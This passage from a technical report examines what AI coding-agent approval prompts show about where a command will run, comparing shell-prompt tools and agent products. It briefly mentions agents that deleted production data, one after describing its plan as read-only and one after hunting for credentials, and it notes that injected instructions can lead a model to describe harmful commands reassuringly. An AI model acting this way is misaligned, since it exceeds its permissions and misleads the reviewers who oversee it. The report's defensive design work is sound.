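2. Split the command into parts at `&&`, `||`, `;`, `|`, `&` and line breaks, using a proper shell parser that ignores these symbols inside quotation marks. If the parser fails, mark every value "unknown".
3. Take the parts in order and fill in the variables whose values the tool knows. If a word depends on the output of another command, mark it "unknown".
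4. For a `cd`, work out the new directory and check that it exists. If the target is unknown, so is the directory from then on.
5. For an `export` or `unset`, update the variables. If an assignment comes directly before a program, as in `KUBECONFIG=x kubectl get pods`, apply it to that program only.
6. For `source` and `eval`, which run further text in the same shell, mark the directory and all variables "unknown" for the parts that follow.
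7. For any other program, find its file and apply the rules for its cluster, account or branch. If a rule needs an unknown value, its result is unknown too.
8. If the program is one that changes a stored setting, such as `kubectl config use-context` or `git checkout`, apply the change to later parts.

In Bash, a `cd` inside parentheses, in a pipeline or in a background job changes the directory only for that part of the command, so the tool gives that part a copy of the current values and discards the copy afterwards. After `||`, the next part runs only if the previous one failed. The tool can't predict whether it will fail, so it has to work out the values for both cases and mark any that differ as "unknown".

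Step 8 assumes that only certain programs change settings, which makes the card useful most of the time but occasionally wrong. Any program could rewrite the `kubectl` configuration file, so a strict tool would mark the cluster "unknown" after the first ordinary program in the command. That would make the card for `npm test && kubectl get pods` useless.

Claude Code already does some of this, but to decide whether to ask for approval rather than to fill in a card. It splits commands at the same symbols and looks for commands nested inside others. In Manual mode it also asks when it can't parse a command, or when the command is longer than 10,000 characters or sets PATH. It also asks when a `cd` comes before an instruction to write output to a file and it can't determine which directory the file will be in. So the parsing is practical in a widely used product, although matching permission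 rules is easier than working out which cluster a command will use.

### A worked example

Suppose the developer with the online shop keeps a separate `kubectl` configuration file in each of the two manifest folders. Both files call their Kubernetes context `shop`. The session is in the test folder, KUBECONFIG isn't set, and the agent proposes:

`cd ../live && export KUBECONFIG=.kube/config && kubectl delete -f .`

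The tool starts in `/home/dev/shop/test`. The first part of the command changes the directory to `/home/dev/shop/live`, which exists and involves no symbolic links. The second part sets `KUBECONFIG` to a relative path, which the tool stores unchanged because `kubectl` will resolve it against the directory it runs in.

In the third part, the tool finds no function or built-in command called `kubectl`, so it searches the PATH and gets `/usr/local/bin/kubectl`. The command has no `--kubeconfig` option, so the configuration comes from KUBECONFIG, which now means the file in the live folder. There is no `--context` or `--server` option either, so the tool takes the current context from that file and follows it to a server address. The result is a context card, a short block in the approval prompt that lists the resolved values and where each came from:

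| | Resolved value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Directory | `/home/dev/shop/live` | `cd` in this command (the session is in `/home/dev/shop/test`) |
| Program | `/usr/local/bin/kubectl` | PATH |
| Configuration | `/home/dev/shop/live/.kube/config` | KUBECONFIG, set in this command |
| Kubernetes context | `shop` | Current context in that file |
| Server | `https://live.shop.example:6443` | Cluster entry in that file |
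| Namespace | `storefront` | The `shop` context |
| Environment diff | `+KUBECONFIG` | Compared with the start of the session |

A simpler tool might have read the directory and the active cluster when the request arrived. It would have shown the test folder and the default configuration's cluster, and both would have been wrong for the deletion. A card showing the wrong context is worse than no card, because it gives the reviewer a reason to approve.

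The source column helps when a value is surprising. A reviewer who sees the live server can tell from this column that the command itself selected it and nobody has changed the session's settings. Some programs already report sources. *How to Get your Default Profile with AWS CLI* shows that `aws configure list` prints both the profile's name and where it came from.

Now suppose the command begins with `cd "$(cat target.txt)"`, which means "go to the folder named in this file". The tool could read the file, but resolving such substitutions in general would require running part of the command before anyone had approved it, so the tool marks the directory "unknown". The configuration, context, server and namespace also become unknown, because the path in KUBECONFIG is relative to the directory. The program remains `/usr/local/bin/kubectl`, provided every entry in the PATH is a full path. If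 KUBECONFIG had also contained a full path, the tool could still have identified the cluster, and only the manifests would have been unknown.

The card should show "unknown" when the tool can't work out a value, preferably with a reason, such as "depends on the output of `cat target.txt`". Reviewers could take a blank line to mean that the value doesn't matter for this command, and showing the session's directory instead would present a guess as a fact. But reviewers may learn to ignore "unknown" if they see it often, which depends on how agents write their commands. A harness could make it appear less often by instructing the model to use the directory field and write out full paths.

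### What a tool can't work out

Scripts are the largest gap because they can change the context while they run. If the agent proposes `./deploy.sh`, the tool can resolve the directory, the file and the active cluster, but the script's second line may be `kubectl config use-context production`, which switches the cluster. Searching the script for such lines would catch simple cases, but a script can also call other scripts or build a command from pieces. An accurate label for the cluster would be something like "`test` when the script starts". The same applies to `make`, `npm run` and every other command that runs instructions from a file.

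With a remote shell, the relevant settings are on another machine. `ssh build-server 'kubectl delete -f .'` logs in to `build-server` and runs the deletion there with that machine's directory, PATH and configuration file, so the cluster selected on the developer's own machine is irrelevant. A card should show the name of the remote machine and mark the rest "unknown", unless the tool logs in and runs its queries there.

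A command can also include its own credentials, as it did with the token in the PocketOS deletion. The developer's stored login is then irrelevant, and the tool can identify the account only if the provider offers a way to look up a token's identity.

Working out the context also adds some delay. Reading a few local files takes a small fraction of a second, and direnv's documentation describes it as fast enough to be unnoticeable even though it runs before every shell prompt. It can still be slow when a project's file does a lot of work, and by default it warns the user after five seconds. The delay from network queries is less predictable, especially over a poor connection or with an expired login.

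A tool can show the local values at once, add the cloud account when the query for it returns, and mark the account "unknown" if there is no result after a second or two. But a reviewer may then approve the command before the account, the most important line, appears. For a command that deletes something, the tool could reasonably keep the approve button inactive until the query finishes or fails.

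## What do shell prompts that name the cluster and colour production teach?

People who type commands by hand can also lose track of which system they are working on, and they had this problem long before agents did. Many put the missing context in the shell prompt, where they see it just before they type. Some add the cluster or server name, and some turn the text red on production machines. Their experience is more useful as a guide to designing such a display than as evidence that it prevents mistakes, because users have mostly judged that by impression.

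### How kube-ps1 names the cluster

kube-ps1 is a script that adds the current Kubernetes context and namespace to the shell prompt in Bash and Zsh. Jon Mosco started it in 2017, and by July 2024 about 3,500 GitHub users had bookmarked it, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Kubernetes prompt info for bash and zsh*. With kube-ps1 installed, the developer with the online shop would see something like `(⎈|test:storefront)` next to the place where they type.

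Mosco, in *kube-ps1*, has the shell run a function each time it is about to draw a prompt. The function takes these steps:

1. It looks for `kubectl`. If the program is missing, the label reads `BINARY-N/A`.
2. It checks whether KUBECONFIG has changed and whether any configuration file is newer than the last reading. If not, it reuses the values it already has.
3. Otherwise, it runs `kubectl config current-context` to get the context and `kubectl config view --minify` to get the namespace. If the context has no namespace, it shows `default`.

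The function runs before the person types anything, so it can't take the command into account. Someone who types `kubectl --context=production delete -f .` after a label that reads `test` will delete objects from production.

The command `kubeoff` hides the label in the current shell, and `kubeon` brings it back. With the `-g` option, `kubeoff` also creates a marker file, so every shell opened later starts without the label. In the documentation that Mosco's version replaced, the reason given for these switches was that the Kubernetes information could be annoying. The label reads `N/A` when no context is selected, but nothing appears in its place when it is hidden, so someone who hid it last week sees the same plain prompt whichever cluster is active.

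By default, the context's name is red for every cluster, both in Mosco's script and in the January 2026 copy in *kube-ps1*, one of Oh My Zsh's add-ons for Zsh. According to the documentation, the red is meant to make the name stand out. A developer who expects red to mean production would also see it whenever they worked on the test cluster.

Users can change this by writing a function that picks a colour from the context's name. In Oh My Zsh's example, names containing `prod` are red, names containing `dev` are green, names containing `staging` or `stg` are yellow, and all others are cyan. The colours are only reliable if contexts are named carefully. A rehearsal cluster's context named `preprod` would be red, and a live cluster's context named `shop` would be cyan.

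Another function can shorten long names. Oh My Zsh's example keeps only the part before the first dot, so `sandbox.k8s.example.com` becomes `sandbox`. But the same rule would shorten both `shop.test.example.com` and `shop.live.example.com` to `shop`, so the reader couldn't tell test from live. An approval prompt on a narrow screen also has to shorten names, and it could remove the same information.

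### When the label is out of date

The shell prints each prompt only once, so if something changes the Kubernetes context afterwards, the old name stays on the screen until the next prompt. This is a problem for anyone with two terminals open, because by default both use the same configuration file. Suppose the shop's developer has terminals A and B:

| Time | What the developer does | Label in terminal A | Context in the shared file |
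|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Finishes a command in A | `test` | `test` |
| 10:05 | Runs `kubectl config use-context production` in B | `test` | `production` |
| 10:20 | Returns to A and runs `kubectl delete -f .` | `test` | `production` |
| 10:21 | Sees a new shell prompt in A | `production` | `production` |

The label changes to `production` just after the deletion. Pressing Enter on an empty line at 10:20 would have corrected the label, but the developer had no reason to do that. The documentation for kubesess, a tool that addresses this problem, describes a typical case in which someone working on a local cluster has to do something quickly in production, opens a second terminal to do it, and then returns to the first.

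kubeprompt avoids the problem by giving each shell its own copy of the configuration. Running `kubeprompt` starts a new shell, copies the current configuration to a temporary file and points KUBECONFIG at the copy. If the developer then switches contexts in terminal B, only B's copy changes, and the label in A remains correct.

A shell started without kubeprompt still uses the shared file. For people who want the label there too, the documentation recommends showing it in a different colour to warn that the cluster name may be wrong. An approval prompt could similarly mark a value that is correct only when a script starts.

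kubesess uses Kubernetes' merging rules instead of a full copy. It writes a small file that contains the selected context and puts it first in KUBECONFIG, where it takes priority. kubectx, a program for switching contexts, gained an option in version 0.10.0 that starts a shell in which only the chosen context exists. The manual page in Debian's *kubectx* (2026) also lists an option for a read-only shell, which would help someone who only wants to look at production.

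SpechtLabs' *kush* (2026) is stricter than kubeprompt. Each shell has one context, and a user has to leave it and start another shell to switch. For a single command, a user can run `kush exec test -- kubectl delete -f .`, and SpechtLabs lists agents as one use for this form. The context's name, `test`, is then part of the command, so it would appear even in an approval prompt that shows only the command.

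Isolation should work for agents without any change to the approval prompt, because a program normally inherits KUBECONFIG from the shell that started it. If the developer starts an agent in a kush shell for `test`, a context switch in another terminal doesn't affect it, and `kubectl --context=production` fails because the agent's configuration has no context with that name. This only guards against accidents, because the original configuration file is still in the developer's home directory. An agent that went looking for credentials, as the one at PocketOS did, could set KUBECONFIG back to that file.

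### Coloured production terminals

A team can set the prompt colour on the server itself, so that everyone who logs in sees it. TrackJS, which makes error-tracking software for web applications, did this after the GitLab outage. It used Ansible, a program that applies the same settings to many servers, to add a few lines to a shell start-up file on its Linux machines. The lines turn the prompt red, and Ansible adds them only where the variable `env` is `prd`.

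TrackJS staff also use Windows servers through a remote desktop. The company considered giving these a red background, but a full-screen window would hide it, so the company coloured the window frames red instead.

This avoids the guesswork in kube-ps1's colour function, because TrackJS had already recorded which servers were production. But the start-up file belongs to one user account, so someone who switches to the administrator's account would get a plain shell prompt unless TrackJS changed that account's file too.

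*How to never forget you're in production*, by Collins-Parks, explains that the software company 15Five puts the environment's name in the shell prompt on all its servers. In production, the name is red and in capitals, which help anyone who can't see the colour. Collins-Parks also suggests an automatic check for Ansible, a tool that can change many servers at once. A plugin would compare the servers Ansible is about to change with the environment the person's terminal is set to, so the check wouldn't rely on anyone noticing the red text.

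Colour alone failed a small team described in *Various prompts*. Around 2011, the team ran a destructive script on the wrong server and took down a chat service, but lost no data. They then made their shell prompts green, red and light blue, but one team member was red-green colour-blind, and the same accident almost happened again.

Some people colour the terminal on their own computer instead. *Oh this is prod*, on morling.dev, describes a setup where the active AWS profile turns the background dark red for production and dark green for development. A fully coloured background is hard to miss for someone who can tell the two colours apart. But if leftover access keys override the profile, the colour can be wrong, and so can a card that shows only the profile's name.

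### Colours in web and cloud consoles

Ruby on Rails, a web application framework, includes a console where a developer can run code inside a live application and change its database. Rails used to print the environment's name only when the console started. *Rails Quick Tip* points out that the name scrolled off the screen after a few commands, which made it easy to confuse terminal tabs.

*Customized console prompt and bugfixes* (Wojtek, January 2024) announced that the console prompt would show the environment, with production in red. The first design showed development and test in green. *Display dev/test env in console prompt in blue instead of green* (Lo, 2024) changed them to blue because colour-blind people can tell red from blue more easily than red from green.

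In August 2025, AWS's web console also began letting administrators choose a colour for each account, shown in the navigation bar at the top of the page (AWS, 2025). Before that, users had to tell accounts apart by their numbers. AWS's documentation suggests green for development, yellow for testing and red for production, which are harder for colour-blind users to tell apart than Rails' colours.

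These tools differ in what a new user sees before changing any settings:

| Tool | What it names | Default colour |
|---|---|---|
| kube-ps1 | Kubernetes context and namespace | Red context for every cluster |
| kubeprompt | Kubernetes context and namespace | Yellow context for every cluster |
| Rails console | Application and environment | Red for production, blue for development and test, magenta for anything else |
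| AWS web console | Account | Grey for every account |

Only Rails separates production from test by default. It can do this because `production`, `development` and `test` are standard names in the framework, as the source code of Ruby on Rails shows. But a team that runs its staging server with the `production` setting would see the red production colour there too. Kubernetes contexts and AWS accounts have no standard names, so someone has to specify which ones are production. An agent tool has the same problem, and a default based on the name would sometimes be wrong.

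A missing colour is also ambiguous when someone has to set the colour up. A grey bar in the AWS console might mean that the account is harmless, that its administrator never chose a colour, or that the user lacks permission to see the colour. An approval prompt that turned red for production would need to mark unclassified targets separately, so that reviewers didn't assume they were safe.

AWS stores the colour with the account, and programs can request it. An agent tool that has already identified the account could fetch the colour the administrators chose, instead of keeping its own list of production accounts. The tool would have to make another network request and would need the same permission that a user needs.

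### Showing the cluster only for relevant commands

Someone who works with Kubernetes and three cloud providers could end up with four labels in every shell prompt, most of them irrelevant to the next command. Powerlevel10k, a theme for Zsh, avoids this by reading the command as the user types. In its standard configuration, the Kubernetes context appears only when the command calls `kubectl`, `helm` or `kubens`, and users can change which commands trigger it. The project's maintainer has stopped adding features, but the idea has spread to other themes. For example, `tide-show-on-cmd` adds it to the Tide theme and checks the command whenever the user types a space.

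A harness could do this more easily than a shell theme, because it has the whole command before it displays anything. A card for `rm -rf build` could show the directory and leave out the cluster and cloud account. A card for `kubectl delete -f .` would show the directory and the cluster.

It is hard to decide which context is relevant to a command. Powerlevel10k checks program names, so a script that runs `kubectl` wouldn't trigger the label. Someone typing the command has probably used the script before, but a person reviewing an agent's command may never have seen it. For scripts and other commands that a tool can't analyse, it would be safer to show every value that could select a target, even though this makes the card longer.

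Powerlevel10k also shortens long directory paths. It always keeps the first and last folders and the top folder of a Git project in full, and it cuts other folder names to the fewest letters that identify them. If `~/shop` is a Git project, `~/shop/live/manifests` can become `~/shop/l/manifests`. A developer who knows the project will recognise the `l`, but a reviewer who doesn't may overlook it, so an approval prompt should shorten other parts of the path before `live`.

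### The evidence behind these tools

The evidence for these displays is testimony. The guide for Gardener, a project for managing Kubernetes clusters, recommends putting the context's name in the shell prompt because it "helps immensely to avoid thoughtless mistakes". Rails at Scale's *Mid Year Review* (2024) credits the new Rails prompt with fewer errors from switching between environments. Neither gives a count of mistakes before and after the change, and neither do TrackJS or Collins-Parks, whose opening story about a wiped production server is hypothetical.

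Some of the testimony comes from people who had just seen an accident. Triton's *How to put some COLOUR in your BASH or KSH prompt* is by a database consultant who started using coloured shell prompts after someone at a client's site accidentally deleted half of a database's storage containers. The article shows plain prompts that look nearly identical, then coloured ones that are obviously different. The difference is obvious to readers who are looking for it, but a person halfway through a repair usually isn't looking for it and usually has only one prompt in view.

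Adopting colours after an accident also makes them look more effective than they may be. Serious mistakes of this kind are rare in any one team, so a team that changes nothing may also go years without another. When a red label stops someone, there is usually no record of it, because the person just closes the window and opens the right one. A company could learn more by giving the labels to half its engineers and comparing how often each half ran commands, even harmless ones, on the wrong system. This would take either many engineers or a long time.

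In *Problems With Database Problems*, however, an SQLServerCentral editorial about the GitLab outage, a database specialist describes trying coloured connections, separate accounts for production and a habit of checking the connection before each command, and concludes that "in the heat of the moment, nothing really works". GitLab's engineer, who probably had the server's short name on his screen, seems to have had the same experience.

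These reports are no more systematic than the favourable ones, but they suggest that labels may fail when a mistake would do the most harm, when a person is tired, hurried and sure of being on the right machine. The favourable reports seem more believable for ordinary work, such as returning to a terminal after lunch and seeing that it's still connected to production. Labels take almost no effort to add, so even a small benefit in ordinary work would justify them for people who type their own commands.

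### How the reviewer's position differs

As they stand, these tools do little for someone reviewing an agent's commands. A harness usually runs commands in a shell that doesn't draw a prompt, so kube-ps1 prints nothing. If the developer started the agent from a terminal with kube-ps1, the last label is above the agent's output and predates the session, and the agent may have switched contexts since. The harness therefore has to display the context itself, even for people who have carefully set up their shells.

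A wrong cluster is also harder to catch on an approval card than in a shell prompt. An operator, meaning someone who types their own commands, usually chose the context, so if they believe they are on the test cluster, the word `production` contradicts that belief. A reviewer may have no such belief, because they neither wrote the command nor selected the cluster, and an agent fixing a live fault might have a good reason to use production. The card shows where the command will run, but the reviewer still has to work out whether that is the right place.

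A tool could show what the reviewer should compare the cluster's name with. If the developer started the session on the test cluster, the card could read "`production` (session started on `test`)". If the task is to clean up the trial copy of the shop, the card could repeat the task next to the cluster's name. This is a proposal that the shell tools haven't tried, since an operator already remembers the starting cluster and the task.

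In other ways, designing for a reviewer is easier than designing for an operator at a shell prompt. An approval prompt appears after the command is written, so it can take account of options like `--context=production`, which a shell prompt can't. The reviewer also sees the context when deciding, whereas an operator may have read the shell prompt several minutes before pressing Enter. But an approval prompt can also go out of date if something changes the context while it waits on the screen.

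An operator with kube-ps1 sees the cluster's name before every command, including the many that only read information, while a reviewer sees it only when the harness requests approval, which might be twice or forty times a day. People might pay more attention to a label they see less often, but shell users' testimony can't show whether they do, and the experiments on cues are better evidence.

Reviewers may also answer on a phone or in a chat channel, where they can't see a red terminal background on the developer's computer. A chat message may not allow coloured text, so the card has to give the target in words, as 15Five's capitals do. If several agents post to one channel, each request also needs to include its own machine, project and cluster, because reviewers have no separate windows to distinguish the sessions. The reviewer may not have started the agent, and would then have even less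 idea of what the context should be.

SQLServerCentral's editorial gives up on colours and recommends that a second person check the code before anyone runs it. Agent approval already works this way, since the agent proposes a command and a person checks it. But a colleague called over during a repair can ask what the command is for and which server it should run on, and will probably get an answer before anyone presses Enter. A reviewer reading a one-line request on a phone has only the information the harness included.

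## What do agent approval prompts show today, and does the command run in the context shown?

Most approval prompts for shell commands show the command's text, and some also show the directory. Of the documentation for Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenClaw, only OpenClaw's describes a prompt that also shows which program file will run and on which machine. None of it describes a prompt that shows the cluster, cloud account or Git branch. The directory a product shows or records can also be wrong. In April 2026, Cursor's staff confirmed that commands were running in a project's main folder when the agent had requested a subfolder.

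### Why commands get less explanation than file edits

The broadest comparison is by Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, who catalogued 21 agent products from public documents as of April 2026. Fifteen of the products ask a person to approve actions while the agent works. The researchers sorted the prompts by what they contain:

- A bare question such as "Allow this action?", with no details. This is the default in Manus, a general-purpose agent.
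- The raw text of the command, which is the default in Claude Code.
- The command with an explanation of its risk. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, gives one when the agent requests wider permissions.
- A diff, which is a line-by-line list of changes to a file. Claude Code shows one for file edits.
- A plan for the whole task, as in the coding agent Devin.
- A summary that the reviewer can expand, as in GitHub Copilot's agent mode.

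The most detailed prompts on this list are for file edits and plans. Products ask about single commands much more often, and the reviewer then typically sees one line of raw text. Wang and colleagues describe the information in this case as the shallowest, although a bare question contains even less on their own scale.

Neglect is probably only part of the reason. A tool can produce a diff before it writes to a file because it already has the exact change, but it has no such preview for an arbitrary command. It could still add the directory and the active cluster to that one line.

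The survey has no category for execution context. A prompt could count as raw text whether or not it included the directory and the cluster, so the survey can't show how many of the 15 products display the directory. It also ranks prompts by their contents and doesn't measure whether reviewers decide better with more information. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the material to settle the categories, then one coded the rest and the other spot-checked it.

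### Six products compared

The table below covers only execution context. "Not shown" means the company's own picture of the prompt doesn't include the value, and "not documented" means the product's material on approvals doesn't mention it. The last two rows come from the survey, and "not recorded" means the survey didn't cover the value. The dates matter because some of these products change every few days.

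| Product and date | Directory | Program file | Machine | Environment changes | Cluster, cloud account or branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, October 2026 | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Codex, April 2026 | Sent to the interface | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
| Cursor, undated forum posts | Shown | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
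| OpenClaw, February 2026 | Shown | Shown | Shown | Listed in January but not in February | Not documented |
| Gemini CLI, April 2026 | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code, April 2026 | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded |

Anthropic's example of a Claude Code approval prompt shows the command `npm test` with a short description, "Run the test suite", above it. Below the command are a line stating that it requires approval and four possible answers. If the developer with the online shop got a prompt like this for `kubectl delete -f .`, it would look the same for the harmless run in the morning and the disastrous one in the afternoon, unless the description mentioned the target.

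Claude Code examines some of the context, but it uses the result to decide whether to ask for approval. In Manual mode, it normally runs read-only `docker` commands without asking, but it asks if an option points the command at a different Docker daemon, the background program that manages containers. It also asks when a command changes directory and then runs `git`, because Git can execute scripts stored in the new directory. In both cases, a careful reader could find the change in the command's text. If somebody switched the Kubernetes context an hour earlier, that change wouldn't appear in the text, and it isn't among the triggers Anthropic lists.

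Claude Code does show a resolved value for some file edits. In Auto mode, if the agent tries to write to a path inside the project but a symbolic link on that path leads outside it, Claude Code asks the user and names the location where the file would end up, unless a rule already allows the write. A prompt for a shell command could similarly show the resolved directory or cluster.

Vibe, Mistral's coding agent, also uses the working directory to decide when to ask for approval. According to Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions*, it asks before a tool reaches a path outside that directory, even through a symbolic link. For shell commands, it checks only the paths written in the command, so it misses any path that a script builds while running. It also wouldn't catch `kubectl delete -f .` run in the wrong folder, because the dot always refers to a path inside the working directory.

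### How Cursor and OpenClaw added context

Cursor's users complained more than once that they weren't shown the working directory. *Show CWD in composer UI*, a bug report on version 0.50.7, describes an agent that tracked its own current directory, but the interface made that directory clear only after a command had run, when it was useful mainly for finding out what had gone wrong.

In a later forum request, Jack_Williams1 asked for a way to see the directory, even if only by hovering over something. He also wanted to see which permissions the agent was requesting, such as full network access or the ability to run outside the sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a command can reach. The newer version showed the directory but not the permissions.

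OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and often control through chat apps. Its central process, the gateway, can run a command on its own machine or send it to another machine, called a node. The machine's name matters as much as the directory, because `rm -rf build` could run on a laptop or a server.

In January, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals (macOS app)* (2026) stated that the approval dialog "should include" the command with its arguments, the directory, an environment diff and any rule that had matched. By 21 February, OpenClaw's *exec approvals* listed the command, the directory, the agent's identifier, the program's resolved path, and details of the machine and the policy, but no environment diff. "Should include" sounds like a plan, so the dialog may never have shown the diff. The documentation for version 2026.6.9 no longer lists the dialog's fields.

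OpenClaw can also forward prompts to chat services such as Slack and Telegram. On Matrix, another chat service, a reviewer can approve a command by reacting to the message with a tick. OpenClaw's *exec approvals advanced* specifies that a prompt posted in the chat where the request began includes the command's text, but it doesn't mention the directory, the program path or the machine. A reviewer on a phone may therefore see less context than one at the computer.

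### What Codex sends to the interface

OpenAI publishes the protocol between Codex and its interfaces so that other companies can build their own interfaces, and its extension for the code editor VS Code uses the same protocol. Before Codex requests approval for a command, it sends the interface a message containing an identifier, the command's text and the working directory. The approval request refers to the same identifier and can omit the command and the directory.

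An interface that builds its prompt from the approval request alone may have no directory to show, even though it received one in a message just before. To show the directory, the developer has to keep that earlier message and match it to the request by their shared identifier. So two interfaces can both follow the protocol correctly and still show Codex users different information.

Codex treats network access differently. Its approval request for a connection includes the destination's host name and the protocol. OpenAI advises developers to build a separate prompt for these requests, because the command field may not contain a meaningful command. If several requests to the same host, protocol and port are waiting, Codex can combine them into one prompt. The reviewer then approves the destination, and that single answer releases them all.

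If Codex stopped a `kubectl` command at the sandbox's network boundary, the resulting prompt might incidentally reveal the cluster by showing the host `live.shop.example`, which isn't in the command's text. The prompt wouldn't appear if the user had already allowed that host or if the command ran outside the sandbox. The documented approval request has no field for a cluster or cloud account, so an interface would have to look one up to display it reliably.

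### When the displayed directory is wrong

Showing the working directory helps only if the command runs there. In April 2026, a user called mbraak tested this in Cursor and posted the results in *Shell tool does not reliably honor working_directory*. He asked the agent to run `pwd`, which prints the current directory, in his project's `backend` subfolder, but it printed the project's main folder. Yet Cursor's record of the session later gave `backend` as the current directory.

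According to the logs, the model had sent the right directory, and Cursor had received it but not applied it. Cursor's staff had first suspected that the model had filled in the request incorrectly, which they said had been the more common cause of such problems. The fault occurred with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and on a colleague's machine. It was present from version 3.1.10 to 3.1.17, including a pre-release build that the staff had expected to fix it. A second user asked for `pwd` in `/tmp` and also got the project's main folder.

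`pwd` is harmless, but with `rm -rf build` the same fault would delete the project's top-level `build` folder instead of the one in `backend`. The thread doesn't include the approval prompt, so it's unclear what a reviewer would have seen. If the prompt took the directory from the agent's request, as would be natural, it would have shown `backend`, and even a careful reviewer would have approved the wrong deletion.

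Cursor 3.16.17 still had a related fault in August 2026, according to a user who reproduced it. The agent asked to run a command in the folder above the open one, but the command ran in the open folder. The text Cursor attached to the output gave the requested folder as the current directory. The agent reads that text, so it chose its next commands based on the wrong location.

A harness can guard against this with fairly little work. It can start the shell, get the shell's actual directory from the operating system, and show that instead of copying the directory from the request. If it can't put the shell in the requested directory, it should report an error and not run the command.

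Crush, an open-source coding agent for the terminal, keeps one shell open for the whole session, so a `cd` in one command affects the next. But its permission dialog always showed the directory where Crush had started. Becker's *sec: show persistent shell path in permission dialog* fixed this by showing the open shell's path instead. The change added two lines of code and removed one.

Suppose the shop's developer had started such a session in `/home/dev/shop/test`, and the agent's third command had been `cd ../live`. Every later prompt would still have shown the test folder. This kind of error is hard to spot because the display is correct at first, so anyone who checks it early has good reason to trust it later.

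*Working Directory Commands in Codex CLI v0.149.0* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that a resumed or copied Codex session may have a different directory from the terminal that launched it, so the terminal can also mislead the user. The August 2026 version added `/pwd`, which prints the session's directory. Before that, users had to find it in a status report among token counts and model details. The new command is an improvement, but users have to suspect a mismatch before they think of using it, and a single command can still set its own directory.

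### Context from the harness and context from the model

An approval prompt can mix text the model wrote with text from another source. In Claude Code's example, the model writes the description "Run the test suite" along with its request. If the description for a deletion were "Remove the finished test deployment", the word "test" would reflect the model's belief about the context, without any check that the deployment was a test deployment.

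That belief can be wrong. The agent that erased Wisp's production database had described its plan as read-only checks. Hidden instructions in a file or web page could also lead a model to write a reassuring description of a harmful command. A lookup by the harness is preferable for context mainly because it doesn't depend on the model's understanding of the situation.

It is not always easy to tell on the screen which values the harness has checked and which the model has only requested. A directory in its own labelled field looks checked, but in Cursor's case the model had requested it and the harness never acted on it. A name in the command's text, such as `test` in `kubectl --context=test`, is also the model's choice. A context card should therefore take its values from lookups and label any unchecked value it has to show as "requested".

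The model's description is still worth keeping because the harness can't supply the command's purpose. Showing the description alongside the execution context could also help the reviewer notice a contradiction. For example, "Remove the finished test deployment" above the server address `live.shop.example` would be a clear warning if the reviewer read both lines.

A reviewer may also be unable to see a correct value because it doesn't fit on the screen. Claude Code keeps a list of recently blocked actions that the user can later approve. A change in the 30 October changelog entry (Anthropic, 2026) prevents users from approving any action on this list that they can't read in full, even if only because the terminal window is too short. The same rule would suit context cards with long paths or cluster names.

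### How OpenClaw ties an approval to what it covers

Even a correct prompt can be out of date by the time the reviewer answers. That may be several minutes later, and by then someone may have edited a script or the agent may have changed its request. OpenClaw's pending approvals expire after 30 minutes by default, which leaves time for such changes. Binding solves this problem by making an approval valid only for the exact command and context the reviewer saw.

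OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes how this works for a command that will run on a node:

1. Before anyone sees a prompt, OpenClaw turns the agent's request into a single plan. The plan contains the command, the directory and details of the session.
2. It stores the plan in the approval record, together with the data it needs to check for changes later.
3. The reviewer approves the request.
4. The gateway sends the stored plan to the node. If the caller has changed the command, the directory, the agent or the session since the request, the gateway rejects the run as a mismatch.

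An OpenClaw approval covers the working directory's canonical path, the exact arguments, any environment variables that the request sets and, where applicable, the path of the program file. If the command runs a script, OpenClaw also tries to tie the approval to the script's contents, and it refuses to run a script that has changed since the approval.

For the developer with the online shop, this would stop some changes and miss others. The last two rows of the table are inferences from the list of what OpenClaw binds:

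| What changes while the approval is pending | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent's request now has a different command or directory | OpenClaw refuses to run it |
| Someone edits `deploy.sh`, the script in the command | OpenClaw refuses to run it, if it was able to bind the file |
| Someone edits a second script that `deploy.sh` loads | The command runs |
| Someone switches the Kubernetes context in the shared configuration file | The command runs, on the new cluster |

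The last case is the dangerous one for `kubectl delete -f .`. The request might arrive while the test cluster is active. The developer leaves it waiting, switches to production in another terminal, then comes back and approves the deletion. The arguments, directory, environment and program file all match the stored plan, so OpenClaw runs the command, which deletes the live shop. OpenClaw neither lists the cluster as a field in the dialog nor includes it in the binding, so the cluster was never part of what the developer approved.

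A harness could close most of this gap by looking up the server's address when it prepares the prompt, checking it again just before running the command, and refusing to run it if the address has changed. A stricter harness could copy the `kubectl` configuration to a private file and set `KUBECONFIG` to that file for this command, much as kubeprompt does for a whole shell. OpenClaw documents neither method.

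### What the binding leaves out

OpenClaw describes its binding of files as "intentionally best-effort", because programs can load code in too many ways for it to track them all. It also warns that approvals reduce the risk of accidents but don't make the filesystem read-only. An approved command can still change any file that its account and sandbox allow.

The difficulty is greatest with interpreters, programs such as `python3` and `node` that run code from a file or from text in the command. If OpenClaw can't tie an interpreter command to exactly one file, it refuses to run the command based on an approval. Examples in its documentation include package scripts, which are named commands stored in a project's settings, and code written directly in the command.

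Refusing is more honest than claiming to have checked something, but package scripts are common in JavaScript projects, and users whose agents need them have to find another way. OpenClaw suggests using a sandbox or a separate machine, or explicitly choosing to trust the command or grant full access. A user in a hurry may well choose full access, which removes the approval prompts.

The binding has also had flaws. OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, records one that OpenClaw planned to fix in version 2026.2.26. OSV's *OpenClaw* records another that OpenClaw fixed in version 2026.4.2.

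Claude Code has a narrower form of binding for its file tools. When a tool opens a file after the permission check, it confirms that the path still leads to the approved location, so a symbolic link changed in between can't redirect it. Anthropic documents no equivalent for shell commands. However, it has removed one way for a session's directory to change unexpectedly. Since 9 November, a device used to control a session remotely through Claude Code's Remote Control feature can no longer move the session to another folder.

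### Approvals that cover future commands

Many prompts offer to remember the answer. A saved approval applies to commands that the reviewer won't see, so it matters even more whether the approval is limited to the context in which the reviewer gave it.

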